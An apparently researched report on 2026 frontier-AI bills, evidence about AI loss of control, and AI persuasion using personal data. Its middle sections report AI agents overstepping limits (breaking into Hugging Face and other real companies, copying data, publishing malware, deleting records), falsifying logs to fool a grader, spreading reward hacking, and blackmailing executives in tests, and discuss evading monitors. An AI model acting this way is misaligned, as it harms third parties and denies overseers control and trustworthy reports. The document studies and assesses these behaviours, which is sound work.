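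While the senators were still talking, 20 organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders on 16 September with three minimum conditions for a federal law (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They said the government, not developers, must set binding safety standards. Independent audits of models must be compulsory, both before developers use them internally and before they release them. Congress must also leave states free to pass stricter laws.

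The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research organisation. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's assembly, signed as an individual. So did Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. MIRI wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, and the Future of Life Institute, another signatory, wants it prohibited. Evidently, some people who want a ban also think lesser rules are worth supporting.

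The letter's third condition divides people who otherwise agree. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought its sweeping pre-emption of state laws made it worse than nothing as written. For three years, the draft would override state and local laws on the development of AI models, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that this could override all three state frontier laws. Developers would have a single set of rules instead of several, but the public would lose existing laws in exchange for a federal regime that might be weaker.

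### Three bills in December

At the start of December, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI before it. Each would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
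|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Schiff (Democrat) | Trahan (Democrat) |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Standards | Binding, set by the government | Licensing requirements | No binding federal standards |
| Power to block | Commerce secretary can block a release | No release without prior approval | Government can block dangerous models |
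| Stricter state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The last row shows a change since the summer, when the Great American AI Act included pre-emption, as the Senate talks did soon afterwards.

According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors took it from the frontier sections of the Great American AI Act and introduced it in July, seven weeks after that draft appeared. Lori Trahan's original partner, the Republican Jay Obernolte, hasn't formally joined the revised bill, though she says they are still talking.

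Under the July version, which does without federal standards, every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model's capabilities, intended uses and risks. The largest developers would also need a verdict from a government-licensed verification organisation. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), each violation could cost a developer up to $1 million per day.

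The verifiers would judge whether a developer's own safety framework was adequate. The *FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) sets the acceptable level of protection by requiring that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Private verifiers would therefore make a judgement that people usually expect from governments. Two honest verifiers could disagree completely, since there is no agreed way to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of losing control of AI.

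The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* defends this design by arguing that capabilities and best practices change too fast for a statute to set detailed technical standards. Amodei's experience with fixed lists supports that argument. But Congress could tell an agency to set and revise the standards, as the SAFE AI Act would, instead of writing them itself or leaving them to developers.

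Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would license advanced models. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current practice. In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that legislation should require them.

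The SAFE AI Act takes that idea further than Schiff's bill by putting government evaluators inside AI developers. The evaluators would test models before developers used them internally, as the coalition letter had demanded, as well as before release. Developers that broke the rules would face civil penalties, and the government could use emergency powers against a model that posed a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

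Testing models before internal use would not by itself have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack took place during a test. Rules on how developers contain and supervise their agents would address such an attack more directly. Under the SAFE AI Act, for example, CAISI could require companies to keep a specified level of meaningful human oversight.

The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hugging Face would be an obvious claimant after an attack like July's, and the airline might be one too if the travel assistant lied about its user's age. In October a House Democrat had proposed a separate bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

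Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills but see a serious weakness in its timetable. The commerce secretary would get the emergency powers almost at once, while most other measures would take effect after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, those measures would start in September 2028. The bill is still a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor. Democrats take control of Congress in January and argue that the speed of AI development demands action, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026). They would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

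### Limiting the pace

Beyond judging individual models, the SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require a developer to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into building them. Hashim and colleagues note that this would be the first bill to address pacing and recursive self-improvement directly, and that it would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Some heads of AI companies have also called for pacing.

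A limit on how fast AI models can be used to develop their successors, or a rule that people must review a certain share of that work, would address a weakness in ordinary testing. Each model in a series could pass its safety test while doing more of the work of designing the next one, until the developer's staff no longer understand what they are approving. No single release would obviously be the one to block, but a speed limit or review rule would apply throughout the process.

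Officials can count chips fairly easily, but the count is an unreliable measure of capability, because a developer might double its models' abilities by using a better method on the same chips. Limits on capability itself avoid this problem only if regulators have accurate tests and developers don't understate their models' abilities on them.

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act is a more modest bill that would gather the necessary information first. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, it would have CAISI track how much AI systems contribute to developing their own successors. Federal evaluators could ask developers for internal figures, including estimates of how much work AI systems complete without human review. A regulator would want these figures before setting limits under the SAFE AI Act. The bill would also support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing.

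### Banning superintelligence

Some supporters think no system of inspection would be good enough. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for building it and broad scientific consensus that developers can do so safely and controllably. Hinton, Bengio, Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and more than 100,000 other people signed it.

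Legislators in two countries have since taken up the idea. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, reported that the Sanders and Casar bill was announced at the start of September 2026. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, described that bill and a British one, and linked both to the fear that increasingly powerful systems will escape human control.

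In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill that stops short of banning superintelligence. It would make the most powerful developers submit models to a Department of Energy programme before marketing them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The programme would also assess whether such systems could become superintelligent or escape human control. If superintelligence seemed likely, officials would draw up options for preventing or managing it, up to nationalisation, according to the bill's text on congress.wiki.

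A ban on superintelligence has to define what it forbids. The natural definition is by ability, but nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until after training, when the forbidden system would already exist. A workable ban would therefore have to forbid something officials can recognise earlier.

Proposals to limit AI training usually set the limit in computing power. In November 2025 MIRI published a draft treaty that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold and well below most estimates of what OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023. The treaty sets the limit so low partly because nobody knows at what level training becomes dangerous, so it would also block many harmless models.

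A fixed limit would also weaken as methods improve. Suppose the computing power needed for a given level of ability fell to a third each year. After five years, a developer could stay within the limit and build a model that would originally have needed 243 times as much computing power. The authorities would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research into better methods, and the draft treaty does restrict some research. A ban that covers research as well as computing power is much harder to enforce and to reconcile with free inquiry.

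Legislators could instead ban a kind of design, such as the long-term planning agents that Cohen and colleagues would forbid, or an activity, such as AI research without human involvement. Inspectors could recognise these before a superintelligence existed. But developers are already building agents that plan over longer and longer periods because customers want them, so a ban on long-term planning agents would have to allow some versions of an ordinary product and forbid others.

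More moderate supporters of regulation also object that a ban in one country would leave developers elsewhere free to continue, while a worldwide ban would need China's agreement and a way to detect cheating. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that attempts to keep powerful AI from most people would be hard to enforce and would leave the world dependent on a few providers. Amodei doesn't rule out much tougher measures. He thinks the most powerful systems may soon look less like aircraft and more like nuclear materials that could be made into weapons. But he wants laws aimed at the dangers emerging now, with preparations to tighten those laws quickly.

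Supporters of a ban can reply that large training runs need huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, so inspectors could count the chips. This would make a ban easier to enforce than one on software alone, and an international limit on very large training runs looks feasible if governments wanted one. Counting chips would help much less to enforce a ban that only one country adopts, or one that defines superintelligence only by what it can do.

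### Where personal data comes in

Almost all of these proposals concern catastrophes, and few deal with developers' use of personal data. The hidden commissions in the earlier example cost travellers £50 million, far below California's $1 billion threshold, and cause no deaths. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule wouldn't help the traveller either, because it covers unintended actions against third parties. She is the developer's own customer, and the developer meant its assistant to steer her.

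Among the frontier rules, the EU's code of practice comes closest to covering developers that use AI to manipulate people. Besides loss of control, it lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk and mentions personalised targeting as one means. It focuses on manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions, so it would apply more clearly to a developer that swayed an election than to one that sold expensive flights. The AI Act's separate ban on manipulative systems and the EU's data protection law cover more of these cases.

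Amodei's essay discusses personal data, but mainly the danger that governments will misuse it. US agencies can buy data that people have shared with private companies and analyse it in bulk, and he wants Congress to close this loophole because AI makes the analysis much more revealing. He also thinks AI companies need stronger checks on their power than private companies usually have. The essay proposes no rule on what a developer may do with the conversations it stores. Government evaluators inside a company might discover that it was rewarding its assistant for earning commissions, but the SAFE AI Act's sponsors present the bill as a defence against threats to public safety, infrastructure and national security.

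## Whether AI systems already act against human interests

Supporters and opponents of regulation disagree about what AI systems do now as well as what they might do later. Showing that a system is dangerous today would require evidence that it can do serious harm, that it tends to do so in situations that encourage it, and that it would have the opportunity outside a test. A model capable of breaking into a bank poses little threat if it never tries to, or if its attempts always fail.

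The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence on each point. AI agents broke into companies' computers to finish tasks that people had set, though nobody had asked them to break in. This was misalignment, and it harmed people on a small scale. People could still stop the agents, so it was not loss of control in the strict sense. Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from tests, although the companies affected were real.

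### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 7 July 2026 OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", secret data that proves the break-in worked. According to the instructions, any other method would fail. But the test's makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness.

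OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate an incident involving AI agents. Two of the researchers were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, noticed other agents running alongside them, and set up a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 1,200 agents used it over the next five days, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, taking over servers and copying private data.

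The agents attacked Hugging Face because they were mistaken about how they would be graded. They had worked out within hours how to produce the correct flag for any task, but held the flags back because they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that a grader would check how they had obtained them. They then spent days trying to learn how this grader worked, and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. OpenAI had no such grader, so the agents could have had perfect scores by submitting the flags they already had.

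METR used an AI model to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, 66 wanted login details or shared computing resources more generally, and 21 wanted to help other agents. (An agent could have several motives, and METR did not have time to check the classifications closely.)

The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data, which it considered improper. METR searched about 1,300 records of agents' runs and found at most six agents that had considered alerting a person, none of which did so.

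This behaviour fits the convergence argument only in part. The argument predicts that, whatever their task, agents will gather resources and access, and these agents did. It also predicts that they will avoid being stopped, but some volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs so that the others could learn from the result. Many of these volunteers had little to lose, because they were nearly out of budget or thought they had already disqualified themselves. Still, most of the theory is about single agents, and a group can pursue resources single-mindedly even if each member is expendable.

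The agents also learned to falsify parts of their own records, and about 7 per cent of the records contained small tests of this. They were trying to fool the grader they imagined. METR found little sign that they meant to deceive OpenAI's staff, although some agents gave malicious files innocent-sounding descriptions when attacking Hugging Face.

METR's findings on motive are less certain than its findings on what happened. Its researchers had six days at OpenAI and far too much text to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and METR could not rule out that its analysis was misleading. The other 95 per cent ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and METR could not question that model. The investigation's agreed scope did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents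 would have done something worse.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched its own records and in September described four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. In each incident, the model had been given a hacking exercise against a fictional target. It was told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected. It was not told which systems were off limits. The incidents involved seven runs in total. In each run, a single copy of a model worked alone for between about 10 and 34 hours.

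| Model | Runs | What it did | Anthropic's view of why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abandon its task | Not yet examined in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records | It knew the company was real but assumed, almost without question, that attacking it was part of the exercise |
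| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into unrelated systems after its target went offline, then stopped when it recognised a real company | It checked whether the internet was real, but interpreted the results in a way that let it continue |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious software in a public library that most Python programmers use, then entered a security company's database | It explained away strong evidence that it was on the real internet |

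Fifteen outside machines installed Mythos 5's software, which the library removed within an hour. Anthropic believes that all of the machines belonged to security companies that examine new packages.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) treated the incidents mainly as operational failures. It was published on 30 July, before the company had found the Opus 4.6 case. The models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic took these statements at face value. In September, the company said it should not have done so.

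Its researchers had by then shown fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence the model had encountered, in isolation. The copies judged 79 per cent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly identified the system as real in about 1 per cent of its steps. The model was able to recognise a real system, but the more committed it was to a plan, the less it acknowledged that the plan might hurt anyone.

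The researchers also replayed parts of the run with changes. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to admit that it might do harm, but no less likely to continue. Telling it outright that a machine was real stopped it from publishing the software by its original route, though in 22 per cent of these replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder to leave other people's systems alone stopped it 90 per cent of the time when it came just before the next step, but only 40 per cent when it came three steps earlier. A safety instruction at the start of a 30-hour task may therefore have much less effect than its wording suggests.

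Anthropic attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no goals beyond the exercise, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide anything. When it replayed the internal research model's run with an instruction allowing the model to give up without penalty, the model gave up every time soon after its target went offline. A system pursuing access for its own sake would probably not have stopped so easily. But the same model's decision to stop in the real incident was lucky. In replays starting from the moment it recognised a real company, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time.

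### Faulty containment or faulty behaviour

Many security experts saw little new in these events. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, an article for the security company Sophos, argues that the Hugging Face case was more about containment than about an attacker, and draws the same lesson from Anthropic's disclosure. Others suspected marketing. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes an analyst who joked that Anthropic was boasting of three victims to OpenAI's one. It also points out that neither company's models would have hacked anyone without prompting.

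People had told the agents to hack something and had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking so the tests would work. Anthropic thinks the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated, and that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

However, poor containment doesn't explain why some models behave worse than others in the same environment. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that models could solve only by going outside the permitted limits. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30 per cent. Containment was equally weak for all three, so the difference came from the models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took a series of unauthorised actions in a separate test by the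 UK's AI Security Institute, which had given it internet access deliberately rather than by mistake.

The improvement in the newer models is good evidence that developers can reduce the problem, and it counts against the idea that systems inevitably become more dangerous as they become more capable. It is less clear how much the improvement proves, because the newer models took harmful actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this case.

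One of the investigators of the July attack wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot and possibly the last one the world will get. The claim that it was a warning is easier to defend than the claim that it may be the last. The agents were persistent and well organised, but they sent each other tens of thousands of messages that anyone at OpenAI could have read.

Evidence from ordinary use is thinner. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that received a routine bug to fix in December 2025. The agent decided that the most efficient solution was to delete the live system and rebuild it, which caused a 13-hour outage. Amazon blamed an employee's choice of access settings, not the AI. The paper also cites a monitoring project that has collected hundreds of incidents from conversations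 and logs that users shared publicly. People tend to share the strangest cases, so the collection can show that a behaviour occurs but not how often. As of June, Bollinger and colleagues knew of no confirmed case of loss of control.

### Blackmail and cheating in the laboratory

The best-known experiments on harmful behaviour are Anthropic's tests of "agentic misalignment", published in June 2025. Researchers gave 16 models from several developers the job of handling email at a fictional company. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive was about to have the model shut down and was having an affair. Nobody suggested blackmail, but Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him in 96 per cent of runs, and leading models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek did so in about 80 per cent or more. Telling the models not to do such things made the behaviour less frequent but did not eliminate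 it.

Claude models released since the autumn of 2025 have almost never blackmailed anyone in these scenarios. Better training is probably part of the reason. But the scenarios were famous by then, and newer models are better at recognising a test, so the results don't show how the models would treat a real executive.

Agents can also learn bad conduct from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems in which one automated check was faulty and rejected correct code. They could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty check, but the rules forbade writing code just to pass it.

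Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, each agent could read a record of its teammates' earlier submissions. Of the agents who saw a cheat that the system had accepted, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat in one experiment, 59 of the 172 agents who saw one (34 per cent) went on to cheat.

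A test of a single agent can therefore be badly misleading about a team. Suppose a developer tests a model alone and accurately reports that it follows the rules 93 per cent of the time. If 16 agents running that model each have a 7 per cent chance of cheating unprompted, independently of one another, the chance that at least one cheats is about 69 per cent. If the system accepts that cheat and the other agents see it, most of them will probably cheat too.

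Vaid offers two explanations, and both may be true. Agents may take the accepted cheat as permission, or they may learn from it a method that works. Either would help explain why, in July, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already established on the message board joined the attack soon after others had shown it was possible.

Not every model behaves this way. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and reported the faulty check in all 84 cases in which it saw one. Vaid warns that the ranking of models may depend on the task, since another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's models. In the largest networks, of 256 agents each, cheating spread widely on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem cheated on it. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming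 problem, so nobody knows how often cheating starts by itself and spreads in real workplaces.

### Whether contrived tests mean anything

Critics say that results like the 96 per cent rate in the blackmail test reflect how researchers designed the experiment more than how the model tends to behave. The researchers threatened the model, gave it a secret it could use and a few hours to act, and left it few other options. They argue that a model trained on a vast number of stories might continue this one in the obvious way without having any lasting tendency to blackmail people.

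The criticism is fair when applied to the numbers. A rate from a scenario built to provoke blackmail doesn't measure how often an email assistant will blackmail someone in an ordinary office, and nobody should quote it as if it did.

But an artificial setting can also make a model look better than it is. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in only 7 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was probably in a test. (The case of Mythos 5 is a reason not to rely too heavily on what models write about this.)

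Strange situations also arise by accident. A contractor's mistake created a situation close to one in which an agent is given an impossible task, told that the internet is fake and then connected to the real one. Anthropic admits that it had never tested for this, and before 2026 a critic might have called such a scenario contrived. AI systems handle so many tasks that even very rare situations occur regularly. If agents carry out a billion tasks a day and one in a million goes dangerously wrong, there are a thousand dangerous failures every day.

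Researchers therefore do better to treat such experiments like crash tests. A crash test shows what happens to a car that hits a concrete wall at exactly 40 miles an hour. Few drivers have that exact crash, and the test doesn't predict how many will.

### Three assessments of the evidence

The widest survey is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries. It found that some risks of general-purpose AI were already causing documented harm, while others were uncertain but could be severe. It placed loss of control in the uncertain group, judging that the systems of the time lacked the necessary abilities but were improving in relevant areas. It also warned that developers could miss dangerous abilities before release, because more models were distinguishing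 tests from real use and exploiting loopholes in tests.

Part of that assessment quickly became outdated. Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour. Five months later, agents worked for days in the attack on Hugging Face. The two cases aren't directly comparable, because the agents in the attack were breaking rules rather than completing tasks. But an agent that can keep up a plan for days has one of the abilities that loss of control would require.

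A narrower and stricter review published in October, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined 19 studies of eight properties that a system might need to escape control. Three reviewers scored whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, covered the whole property and applied outside the laboratory. One serious failing was enough to make a study's evidence "speculative".

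Six of the eight properties were rated "weakly plausible": strategic deception, reward hacking (earning a reward by exploiting flaws in how people measure success), self-preservation, persuasion, agency, and pursuing the wrong goal in new situations. The evidence was contradictory on whether models can copy themselves to other computers without help. The evidence on situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running, pointed slightly against models having it. The soundest study found evidence against it, and the two studies that found evidence for it did not separate real self-knowledge from memorised facts.

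"Weakly plausible" describes the quality and direction of the evidence, and doesn't mean that the danger is unlikely. No study scored well on whether its results would apply in the real world. The review's finding that the evidence is weak is more credible because its lead author works at the Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban on superintelligence, so the finding goes against his employer's interest. The review covers models only up to mid-2025, so the incidents of 2026 could not affect its scores.

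In the most ambitious of the three, *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to predict failures. They score models on misaligned motive, capability for harm and ability to evade monitoring, then multiply the scores because a system would need all three to escape control. A model that scores 0.8 for motive, 0.8 for capability and 0.1 for evasion would get 0.064, the same as a model that scores 0.4 on each. The two models would need different remedies, and the separate scores show which.

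Researchers tested 13 models in 400 simulated cases and counted a failure only if the model achieved a harmful aim and a monitoring system missed it. The overall scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the models' average failure rates, accounting for about 70 per cent of the variation between models. For individual scenarios, the correlation fell to 0.57, or about a third of the variation. Capability alone did not explain the results, since GPT-5.2 failed much less often than Gemini 3 Pro although the two were about equally capable.

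The "loss-of-control score" is useful for comparing models and finding their weak points, but its name is too strong. The score predicts failures in simulations, and nobody can yet check whether it predicts real ones. Even in the simulations, some correlation was to be expected, because Huang and colleagues designed the cases by combining the same properties that the score measures.

METR's judgements about particular models have been fairly reassuring. In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". In November, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold for automated AI research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

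The March judgement rested partly on the public having used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. An early version of that model had already broken into outside systems in January, but Anthropic didn't discover this until August. The break-in happened in a test rather than in public use, so it doesn't refute METR's conclusion, but it does show that not having heard of an incident is weak evidence that none has happened.

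These three assessments are compatible. Present systems sometimes cause harm that nobody wanted, and they have some of the abilities and tendencies that loss of control would require. None of the assessments shows that a present system could take control and keep it.

### Why clean results settle so little

The theory is about agents that plan better than people do over long periods and could win a conflict with them, so weak evidence that present systems act against human interests does not refute it. An agent that knows it would lose a conflict has no reason to start one, so both sides expect weak systems to behave well. The October review makes a similar point about its own findings.

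A model that behaves well in a test may only be waiting to act against human interests. Allowing for this keeps the theory that AI could turn against people from being refuted unfairly, but also makes it hard to test. If misbehavior counts as evidence for the theory and good behavior is consistent with it, it can seem that no test result would count against it.

Passing a safety test is only weak evidence that an AI model is harmless if a dangerous model would usually recognise the test and pass it. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model would turn against people if it could get away with it. Such a model would pass its safety tests 90 per cent of the time, because it usually recognises them, and a harmless model would pass 95 per cent of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls only from 10 to 9.5 per cent. If it fails,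 the chance rises to 18 per cent. If testers disguised the tests so well that only 20 per cent of dangerous models passed, a pass would cut the chance to about 2 per cent.

The weakness is therefore more in the tests than in the theory. The theory also predicts that as today's agents plan further ahead, they will gather more resources than their tasks need, resist interruption more often and hide more from the people in charge. The evidence so far is mixed. The agents in July did collect access and login details, which should make anyone who rejects the convergence argument uncomfortable. But they rarely tried to deceive their developer's staff, and Anthropic's newer models are less reckless than Mythos 5 was, which should mildly reassure anyone who takes the argument seriously.

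The case of Mythos 5 also revealed a problem that theorists had not emphasised, because the model treated the real world as a test and behaved badly as a result. The usual fear is that a model will recognise a test and behave well until its release. A developer that trains its models largely in simulations may teach them that their actions have no consequences.

### What would change minds

Finding out what caused the incidents would provide some of the most useful evidence. According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigators should ask, among other things, whether the behaviour goes back to particular training runs, whether the developer's remedies deal with the cause, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. If investigators traced the July attack to a few badly designed training tasks that had rewarded cheating, and models trained without those tasks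 never did anything similar, that would support the view that the incidents are ordinary engineering faults. Anthropic looked for a single cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and did not find one, although it found that more safety training reduced the problem. It has since agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents independently.

People who fear loss of control should also become less worried if several generations of more capable models behaved well in situations they could not have recognised as tests. It would help if evidence from the models' internal workings was consistent with their behaviour. Anthropic's current methods for examining those workings gave only weak hints about whether Mythos 5 believed what it wrote. It would be a particularly good sign if an agent discovered other agents breaking the rules and reported it to a person without being told to, since none of the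 agents in July did so.

Sceptics should worry more if agents began to resist correction when doing so did not help with a task. In every known break-in so far, the agent was working on an exercise that people had set. Evidence that agents hide their actions from people, and not just from an automated grader, should also worry sceptics. So should a serious attack by an agent in ordinary use, if its safeguards were working, it had been told clearly what was off limits and nobody had told it to hack anything. A leaky test environment could not explain such an attack, which would leave the model itself as the explanation.

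## How far personal data lets developers influence people

Whether a developer could turn its customers' data against them depends on how people respond to advice, so the break-ins of 2026 are little evidence either way. For a developer to do this, three things must be true: AI can persuade people, knowing about a person makes it more persuasive, and a company could use this on millions of people without their noticing. Experiments clearly show that AI can persuade people, but they show only a small benefit from adding personal data, at least the kinds researchers have tried. Unnoticed influence looks much easier in shopping than in politics.

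### What Cambridge Analytica could do

The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica is the usual example of personal data being used to influence people. Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, built a Facebook app with a personality quiz. About 300,000 people used it, but the app also collected data about their Facebook friends, for a total of as many as 87 million people. Kogan predicted people's personalities from what they had "liked", and his company sold data on about 30 million American voters to Cambridge Analytica, which shut down amid the scandal in 2018. Critics alleged that campaigns had used the consultancy's data in the Brexit vote and the 2016 US presidential election, according to Silicon UK's *Cambridge Analytica Not Involved In Brexit Vote, Watchdog Concludes*.

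Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, investigated Cambridge Analytica for three years. In its final letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) concluded that the firm had mostly used ordinary software that anyone could download. The firm advertised more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, which the regulator thought might be an exaggeration. One list from 2015 shows only about 10 data points per person on personality. The firm's predictions were probably much less accurate for people whose data had not gone into its models, and some of its own staff doubted them. The regulator also found that the firm had taken no part in the Brexit campaign beyond some early enquiries.

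The data was misused, and Facebook paid fines of £500,000 in Britain and $5 billion in the United States. But the ICO could not establish which campaigns had used Kogan's data, and it did not measure whether any advertisement changed a vote. The case is good evidence that companies can improperly collect personal data on a huge scale, but not that they can use it to control voters. Firms that sell persuasion also have a strong incentive to exaggerate how well it works, as Doctorow argued against Zuboff.

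### How persuasive a conversation is

A chatbot can answer objections, which an advertisement can't. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of this, with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. On average across versions of the experiment, the conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

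Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked better than telling it to use moral appeals or storytelling. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, and had the chatbot send the one it rated highest out of at least 12. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as one version of the much larger GPT-4o. A group without a large developer's resources could therefore build a persuasive chatbot.

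The most persuasive methods also tended to make the models less accurate. When every setting was chosen for persuasion, the estimated effect rose to 15.9 points, but almost 30 per cent of the models' factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. Falsehoods don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, because telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. A model that makes 22 factual claims in a short conversation may run out of accurate ones. If so, a developer that trained its assistant to persuade could mislead people without deciding to lie.

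These figures measure opinions, and people may change their opinions without changing what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that AI could also get people to sign real petitions and donate to charity, in experiments with 14,779 participants. But it found no sign that the conversations with the largest effects on opinion also had the largest effects on behaviour, so researchers can't convert a shift in opinion directly into a number of votes or purchases.

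### What personal data adds

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence for personalised persuasion. In the study, 900 people debated topics such as school uniforms for about ten minutes, against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. GPT-4 with this information had 81.2 per cent higher odds of raising the participant's agreement with its side than a human opponent without it. GPT-4 without the information had 21.9 per cent higher odds than the same human baseline, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

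Hackenburg and colleagues found that personal information made very little difference to how persuasive models were. They told models what each participant thought at the start and why, and some versions also used nine demographic and political facts. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, about a twentieth of the effect of an average conversation, and no method added more than one point.

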